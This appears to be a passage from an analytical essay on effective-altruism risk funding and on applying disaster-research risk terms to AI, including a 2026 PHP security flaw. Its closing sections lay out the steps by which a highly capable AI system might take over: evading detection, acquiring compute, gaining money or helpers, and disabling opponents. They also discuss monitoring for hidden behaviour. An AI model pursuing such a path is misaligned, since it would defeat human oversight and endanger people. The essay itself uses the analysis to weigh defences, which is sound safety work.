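| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

AI received roughly a third of the 2025 total and biosecurity about 6 per cent. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, puts the AI figure for 2025 at about $400 million because it counts a different set of funds. Both AI figures are several times the bulletin's $60 million estimate for the next-largest donor, Longview Philanthropy.

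A third fund, Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, covers catastrophic risks outside these two programmes. Its listed areas are academic research, support for the EA movement and similar networks, and help for people changing careers, with AI and biotechnology as the main concerns. Coefficient Giving has supported general resilience through other grants, such as one in 2020 to Pennsylvania State University for research on emergency food, but none of the three funds has the stated purpose of preparing for global disasters of any cause.

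A budget divided by hazard can still pay for more than preventing those hazards. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity plan has four parts: protective equipment such as respirators, buildings that resist the spread of disease, detection systems that work for any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. Respirators and safer buildings reduce exposure, vaccines reduce vulnerability, and detection adds coping capacity. All four could help against a pathogen that nobody has foreseen. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals likewise covers both preventing engineered threats and responding if prevention fails. The premise that EA sorts its work by hazard is broadly right, but EA also works on exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity. It mostly lacks work on weaknesses that pandemics, wars and crop failures have in common.

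### Whether the lesson of disaster research carries over

The leading theories in disaster research and the UN's definitions no longer centre on hazards, but Alexander found that hazard-based work still dominates the field's practice. EA is therefore less of an outlier than the contributors suggest.

A bigger problem with the analogy is that people decide whether to build an AI system. Disaster researchers turned to vulnerability partly because nobody can stop an earthquake, whereas people can strengthen buildings, and that reasoning applies only to hazards that nobody can prevent. Even some natural hazards can be removed. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox, and the virus now officially exists in only two laboratories.

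Cremer and Kemp make much of the case that the largest hazards are preventable. They cite a best guess of at most 0.05 per cent per century for the risk of extinction from natural hazards, against estimates of 1 in 6 or more for existential catastrophe from all causes. Most of the difference comes from what people make or do. They therefore ask why the field so rarely considers stopping dangerous technologies. They blame technological determinism, the belief that powerful technologies will arrive whatever anyone decides, so the only choice is which to build first.

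They cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States used it during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against hostile uses seems to have curtailed further research. The treaty shows that states can restrain a technology, but it is a weak precedent for AI. Weather modification had doubtful military value and no large industry depended on it, whereas Coefficient Giving cites "unprecedented revenue growth" at the leading AI companies as one reason to expect powerful systems soon.

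If Cremer and Kemp are right that dangerous AI can be prevented, their point counts against the simple appeal to disaster research, because prevention is work on the hazard. Cooke tries to treat prevention as a way of reducing exposure. He writes that a hostile superintelligent AI might expose everyone, but nobody is exposed to it yet, so researchers should ask which steps would lead to that exposure. The question is useful, but in the UN's vocabulary exposure means being within a hazard's reach, and stopping anyone from building the system removes the hazard itself.

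The habit of looking behind the immediate cause does carry over from disaster research. Disaster researchers use the Pressure and Release model to trace weak houses to the distribution of land and power. Researchers can likewise trace a dangerous AI system to competition between companies and between states, and Cooke notes that root causes can generate technological hazards as well as vulnerabilities. This is a reason to work on treaties, liability and commercial incentives as well as technical safety. EA came to such work late. The contributors wrote in 2023 that its reluctance to slow AI was well known but had begun to change. By 2026 the *AI safety funder bulletin* listed speed limits, liability laws and off-switches among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances one of the larger AI safety funds.

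### When reducing vulnerability does more

The contributors concede that reducing a particular hazard may sometimes be the most effective option. But they want people to start with a strong presumption that it isn't, and to conclude otherwise only after a detailed assessment, because experience with other disasters suggests it usually isn't. That experience comes largely from hazards that nobody could prevent, so it is a poor guide to hazards that people create.

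A detailed assessment would have to compare how much risk different interventions remove, as in this invented example. Suppose hazard A has a 10 per cent chance of occurring this century and, if it occurs, a 50 per cent chance of leading to an existential outcome. Hazards B and C each have a 5 per cent chance of occurring and, if they occur, a 2 per cent chance of leading to an existential outcome. The summed risk is 5 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 5.2 per cent. Cutting the probability of A by a tenth, from 10 to 9 per cent, removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, while halving vulnerability to B and C removes only 0.1.

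Suppose A also has only a 2 per cent chance of leading to an existential outcome. The summed risk is then 0.4 per cent. Halving vulnerability to all three hazards removes 0.2 percentage points, whereas cutting A's probability by a tenth removes 0.02. The ranking has reversed, but two assumptions have changed: how deadly A is, and whether the work on vulnerability helps against it. The table shows the effect of each separately.

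| Chance of an existential outcome if A occurs | Vulnerability work helps against | Points removed by cutting A's probability by a tenth | Points removed by halving vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | B and C only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50% | A, B and C | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 2% | B and C only | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 2% | A, B and C | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Work on vulnerability does worse only when hazard A is very deadly and the work does nothing against it. The result therefore depends on whether general resilience helps against the deadliest hazard, and it would not have to help much. In the first row, the two options would tie if work on vulnerability also lowered A's chance of leading to an existential outcome from 50 to 46 per cent. For someone who thinks AI is hazard A, evidence on whether society's resilience can limit harm from AI matters far more than the history of disaster research.

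The example assumes that all these changes cost the same, which is unlikely. It also adds up the hazards as if they were independent, which the contributors reject. If B were a war that drove governments to rush to build A, preventing or containing the war would also make A less likely, and the table would understate the value of doing so. Ord's risk factors allow for this kind of effect.

The other advantage the contributors claim is protection against unknown hazards. An example from their own movement is the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major EA donor. The contributors knew of nobody in EA who had estimated the probability of a collapse. In a later reply to comments, they argued that a simple map of the movement's dependencies would have revealed its exposure and vulnerability. Having more donors would have reduced the harm to the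 movement whether FTX failed through fraud, a market crash or a lawsuit.

John Halstead, an EA researcher who disagreed with much of the post, objected to drawing lessons from FTX for existential risk, arguing that a threat to one organisation and a threat to humanity are completely different. He did not address the argument from disaster research. The FTX case supports general preparation only where an unforeseen hazard does a familiar kind of damage, such as the loss of a donor, which is familiar whatever the cause. Similarly, stored food would help after any disaster that ruined harvests, including one nobody had imagined, but it would not stop a pathogen from spreading.

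### Robust and optimal spending

The contributors take their definition of deep uncertainty from a society of decision-making specialists. Under deep uncertainty, the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences, how probable the inputs are, or which consequences matter and how much. An optimal allocation of money is the best possible one, which in EA usually means the one with the highest expected value if the estimates behind it are accurate. A robust allocation stays close to the best even if conditions change or the estimates prove wrong. One of the contributors' examples is the Dutch "Room for the River" programme, in which engineers moved dikes back and lowered flood plains so that rivers could cope with a wide range of floods.

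Suppose a funder cannot tell whether the first or the last row of the table's invented figures is true, and half the money does half the good. Spending everything on A removes 0.5 points if the first row is true but only 0.02 if the last one is, a tenth of what was possible. Splitting the money equally between A and vulnerability is more robust, because it removes 0.3 points in the first case and 0.11 in the second, more than half the best possible result in each. But if the two rows are equally likely, the split removes about 0.21 points on average, against 0.26 for spending everything on A, so the funder gives up about a fifth of the expected benefit in exchange for robustness.

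There is good reason to distrust the estimates that an optimiser would use. Cooke reports that nearly all the figures for existential risk in the popular press, including Ord's 1 in 6, are one person's judgement with little or no stated method. Cremer and Kemp warn that expected value is least reliable when probabilities are small and uncertain, because a large enough imagined benefit can outweigh even the tiniest probability. People who prioritise AI usually answer that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. Cremer and Kemp object that this sidesteps the problem, because it settles the matter only for AI and only for people who trust the doubtful estimates, and leaves open whether anyone should act on very unlikely or speculative risks. For AI, the answer is stronger than they allow, because the true probability could be several times lower than an estimate of 1 in 10 and still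 justify a large effort.

Spreading money also has costs beyond the one in the example. Cooke accepts that giving up prediction and optimisation means missing opportunities in areas that turn out to be predictable, and he treats robustness and optimality as two ends of a spectrum. He adds that many of the qualitative methods recommended for exploring the future make no testable predictions, so it is hard to tell good ones from bad. A funder also cannot cover every conceivable danger, and choosing which to include requires the same uncertain judgements about importance that spreading the money was supposed to avoid. Timing matters too, and Coefficient Giving says it is accelerating partly because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, in which case money that reached the field later could be wasted.

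Optimisers also have reasons to diversify, since the first million dollars in a field usually does more good than the hundredth. Coefficient Giving tries to move money between causes until an extra dollar would do about the same good in each. It also says it spreads its AI grants over work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". So it already does some of what the contributors wanted, but the futures it considers are mostly different courses that AI might take. The remaining disagreement is about how far to spread money beyond AI and pandemics.

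### A dispute about what counts as an argument

Later in January 2023, another forum user reposted the passages on method for separate discussion. One commenter, who thought AI was the most serious existential risk, was tired of indirect arguments. The commenter said that telling people they were biased, too alike or not respectful enough of experts gave them no reason to change their minds about AI itself. The commenter wanted critics to show that the chance of AI killing everyone this century was very small, for example below 2 per cent, or that nobody could reduce it.

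Another user replied that critics could meet this demand only by splitting risks up and putting numbers on them, which was the framework they were disputing. A third still considered AI and engineered pandemics extremely important, but thought that other methods might change how people tackled them. Someone else suggested that looking for vulnerabilities might reveal a vulnerability more pressing than AI, and noted that Bostrom had already described a candidate. The first commenter accepted this last kind of argument, as long as critics named the vulnerability.

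That is a reasonable condition. The critics are entitled to reject Ord's table of probabilities, but a funder with a limited budget must still compare AI with something, and "vulnerability" in general is too vague to fund. Food supply is specific enough. In 2025 ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, appealed for $800,000 to avoid halving its budget for work on feeding people after a nuclear winter, a severe pandemic or a breakdown of infrastructure, and noted that funding priorities were shifting toward AI safety. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, and ALLFED's whole appeal was for less than 0.25% of that amount. A funder could therefore test the case for general resilience without giving up much of its work on AI, though the comparison doesn't show that ALLFED's work is effective.

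## What the three terms mean when the hazard is AI

Some writers on AI apply the risk formula to the weaknesses of an AI system and the organisation running it, and others apply it to the weaknesses of the surrounding society. If someone tricks a chatbot into helping to make a poison, the chatbot's poor safeguards are a vulnerability of the AI system. A hospital's lack of antidotes is a vulnerability of society, and different people would have to fix it.

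### Vulnerable AI systems

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) mainly had AI systems and their operators in mind. They matched four kinds of safety research to the terms of the formula. Alignment research tries to make systems less inclined to deceive people or seek power, which reduces the hazard. Monitoring looks for misuse and hidden behaviour, which they say reduces exposure. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, which reduces vulnerability. "Systemic safety" deals with wider problems, such as malicious uses of AI and poor decision-making, and acts on all three terms.

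Monitoring fits the three terms least well. A monitor that detects strange behaviour is like a flood warning, which would count as coping capacity in the UN's vocabulary. The monitor reduces exposure only if somebody then disconnects the system.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version of the formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

They divide by the ability to cope because people who lose control of a powerful AI system may have none. A company can restore a crashed server from a backup only while it still controls the server and the backup. They also conclude that the risk of existential catastrophe is "limitlessly great", because such catastrophes are permanent by definition.

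That conclusion takes the formula too literally. Hendrycks and Mazeika say the multiplication signs only indicate that the terms interact. Dividing by zero would also give the same infinite answer for every existential risk, whether its probability was 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, so nobody could use the formula to compare AI with asteroids. If an earthquake would kill 1,000 people and rescuers could normally save 400 of them, having no rescuers means 1,000 deaths, not an infinite number. Hendrycks and Mazeika are still right that when recovery is impossible, all the protection has to come from the other terms.

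### Vulnerable countries

AI developers usually assess risk by testing what a model can do. But the same model could do more harm in a country with weak hospitals and outdated software. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) therefore propose assessing the country as well as the model. They sort indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Adaptive capacity means policies that reduce the risk over the medium to long term.

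They tried the framework on Australia, for the risk that people use AI in cyber, chemical or biological attacks. The data came from government publications, international indices and academic studies. These are some of the results:

| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff had been attacked (OECD average 19.5%) | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people (OECD average 4.6) |
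| Coping capacity | 1.8 million developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, a stand-in for the number of security professionals | 61.1% for medical supply chains and stockpiles on a health security index (15th in the world) |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA |

Gandhi and colleagues concluded that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of purchases and training for chemical and biological attacks, its government's security practices and its cybersecurity workforce. They gave no overall score because they had not defined an adequate level of resilience or collected the same data for other countries.

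The data were also patchy. One international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, although 85 per cent of government bodies fell short of the required practices. One entry relied on the AI model Claude, which gave Australia's health response plan a B− against a NATO standard.

Even good data might not predict how a particular country would fare. The health security index that supplied many of the Australian figures ranked the United States and Britain first and second in 2019, and both then suffered heavy losses from COVID-19. The index still seems to be informative across countries as a group. After adjusting for age and under-reporting, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in 2023 that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths.

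The framework also has no category for exposure. It counts both reliance on digital services and the presence of terrorist groups as vulnerability, though terrorist groups would normally be part of the hazard. This makes the results harder to act on, because police deal with terrorists, whereas a bank that relies too much on one online service needs an alternative.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such assessments to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in each country. This approach would work better for local harms than for attacks that cross borders, since someone in a well-defended country can use a model to attack a poorly defended country.

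The framework draws on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, which traces how an AI capability is developed, spreads and is used harmfully, causing an initial harm and then a wider impact. Most safety policies target the first two stages, development and spread. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become less effective as training costs fall and more people can build powerful systems, so they look for ways to intervene at later stages.

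"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" groups interventions into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean making prosecution more likely, so that fewer people try. Defence could mean securing the grid's computers, and remedy could mean backup generators for hospitals. In disaster research terms, the first reduces the hazard, the second reduces vulnerability and the third adds coping capacity. The causal chain from AI use to harm is more useful for planning than the risk formula, because it shows who could act and when.

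### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An emergency in October 2026 tested several of these defences at once. About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed signs of a serious flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found, but nobody could show how an attacker would use it. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, because every option risked disrupting other software or creating new weaknesses. Work stalled repeatedly over months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

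On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, whose researchers had used AI, reported that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on servers. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) credits an OpenAI model with the discovery.

The hazard was an attacker who knew how to exploit the flaws. Every reachable site running PHP was exposed, and the vulnerability was the faulty code, which AI did not create. AI helped make a theoretical weakness in that code exploitable in practice, and it could have done the same for criminals. Coping capacity included people who could write a fix, arrangements for distributing it, and each site's ability to install it.

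The causes went back further, much as in the Pressure and Release model. Whittaker (2026) points out in *PHP had a rough week for security* that large companies depend on PHP without paying their share of its upkeep. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. AI-assisted research had also increased their workload. Between July and October they worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

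The maintainers planned to give fixes to the largest hosting companies before announcing the flaws. Two days before the planned release, reference numbers for the flaws began circulating online, and the project published the fixes the next day, 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, and millions by the following day.

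Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, which cut their exposure but also shut out customers. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes less prepared operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all and where to get the fix. A list of the software they ran would have saved them that time, for this flaw or any other.

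Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attack as of 22 October. Eight days later, Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. He credited the early fixes for large hosts, the difficulty of using the flaws, and luck. The German cyber agency's vice-president also said the flaws seemed harder to use than expected, although one security startup said it had built a working attack in less than a day.

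It is therefore hard to say how much the preparation helped, as it is with the low death toll from Cyclone Sidr. The good news may also have been premature. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 4 November that an attack using the flaws was severely damaging servers. Two weeks later the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which they had only partly fixed in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

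### Hazards that look for weak points

Unlike a storm, an attacker can choose to strike the weakest building in a city, and so could an AI system pursuing a goal of its own. Hendrycks and Mazeika call a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability a "threat". For threats, vulnerability partly determines where the hazard strikes, so multiplying hazard and vulnerability as if they were independent gives the wrong answer.

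Suppose 100 companies supply a country's power and 10 of them have a serious weakness. A storm hits one company at random and does serious harm only if that company is weak. An attacker examines 20 randomly chosen companies and attacks any weak one it finds, while a more capable attacker examines all 100. The table gives the chance of serious harm in each case.

| Companies with the weakness | Storm | Attacker examines 20 | Attacker examines all 100 |
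|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 68% | 100% |
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repairing five companies halves the risk from the storm but reduces the risk from the limited attacker by only about a quarter. Repairing the other five then removes the remaining 68 points. The first repairs therefore reduce risk less against an attacker than against a storm, and the last repairs reduce it more. Against the attacker who can examine everything, only repairing all ten reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, though partial protection could still limit how many companies fail.

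AI can make attackers more thorough, but defenders can use it too, and they have some advantages: they can search their own code before releasing it, and strong defenses may deter attacks. In the PHP case, researchers using AI reported the flaw more than two months before the public announcement. The PHP team uses AI to check and group reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every fix, and millions of sites then have to install the fixes. If AI speeds up discovery more than repair, the number of known but unrepaired weaknesses will grow. Funding for maintainers and automatic updates might then help more than another tool for finding flaws.

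Exposure to AI is also hard to reduce because it usually comes with benefits. People farm volcanic slopes for similar reasons. A hospital that lets an AI system manage its records may save staff time and make fewer mistakes, but an error or attack can then affect every patient. Gandhi and colleagues give an example of such dependence from ordinary software. Australian banks, airlines, police and media had installed CrowdStrike's security software to protect themselves, but a faulty update in July 2024 disrupted their operations and cost more than A$1 billion.

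Organisations can guard against such failures without giving up useful software. They can limit what an AI system can access, keep a manual alternative, and avoid all depending on the same supplier. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend a version of the first measure called the "principle of least privilege", which gives a system only the permissions its task requires.

### Gradual harm

The concept of vulnerability is most useful for explaining scenarios where AI weakens society over many years. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions erode institutions, markets and trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

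Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars. AI is the hazard in the cyberattack, but its earlier effects also made society more vulnerable and less able to cope.

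*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, makes the related argument that AI could increase the danger from other sources, such as nuclear war, by changing who holds power and by damaging the information people rely on. AI would not have to be more capable than people to have these effects. On this view, someone worried about AI has reason to work on election security, independent journalism and communication between nuclear powers, even though none of these is part of an AI system.

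But Kasirzadeh's scenario relies on the hazard more than the theory suggests. In the theory, a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, yet simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past collapses did not end humanity in the same way as Liu and colleagues, by arguing that the world is now far more connected. Again, this doesn't explain why a collapse would be permanent. The scenario explains well how AI could make many disasters worse, but it gives much less reason to expect extinction.

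### Takeover by a far more capable system

Liu and colleagues conceded that some hazards are so large that vulnerability hardly matters. An AI system that is far more capable than people and acts against them may be one of these. In Kasirzadeh's decisive scenario, the system gains computing power, uses it to become more capable, and then gains more, and nothing in society is strong enough to stop it. Such a system resembles the attacker who examines all 100 companies. People could repair most of their weaknesses and still lose through one they had missed, which might be one that nobody knew existed. Gandhi and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it.

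Reducing vulnerability could still help, because even a very capable system has to take over through a series of steps. It might need to avoid detection, obtain computing power, gain money or human helpers, and disable its opponents. If it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of these four steps, its overall chance is about 66 per cent. If better defences lower each chance to 80 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 41 per cent. That 25-point drop is much larger than the four points needed for a tie in the earlier comparison of hazards.

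But if the system is so capable that the same defences lower its chance of success at each step only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent, its overall chance hardly changes. The steps may also not be independent, since a system that can defeat one defence can probably defeat others. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how large the gap in capability would be when a system first tried to take over. If early attempts come from systems that are only somewhat more capable than people, or that other AI systems can help contain, defences could stop them and give people time to respond.

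In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan favour resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against risks from AI. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

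*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues for putting more of the protection against misuse in email filters and other defences outside the model, because a model asked for a persuasive email often can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. It also argues that confining powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. These are good arguments about misuse, where many people have similar tools and defences that fail can usually be improved. They are weaker when applied to an AI takeover, which might leave no chance to try again.

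In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people could not defend themselves against a superintelligence any more than an amateur could beat the best chess program, even though nobody can predict the winning moves. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system, because they think humanity would not survive the first failure. Kasirzadeh, who takes gradual harm just as seriously, also thinks that decisive risk calls for central controls on development, similar to those on nuclear weapons.

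If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the gap in capability, spending on resilience would do almost nothing against a takeover, however neglected resilience is. Their proposal would still have to work in every country that could build such a system. If the proposal failed and the first dangerous systems were weaker than they expect, earlier work on defences could matter a great deal. The most relevant defences would be secure data centres, limits on what AI systems can access, and a tested way to shut those systems down. Food reserves could help survivors of a war or a blackout, but would do little to stop an AI system from taking control.
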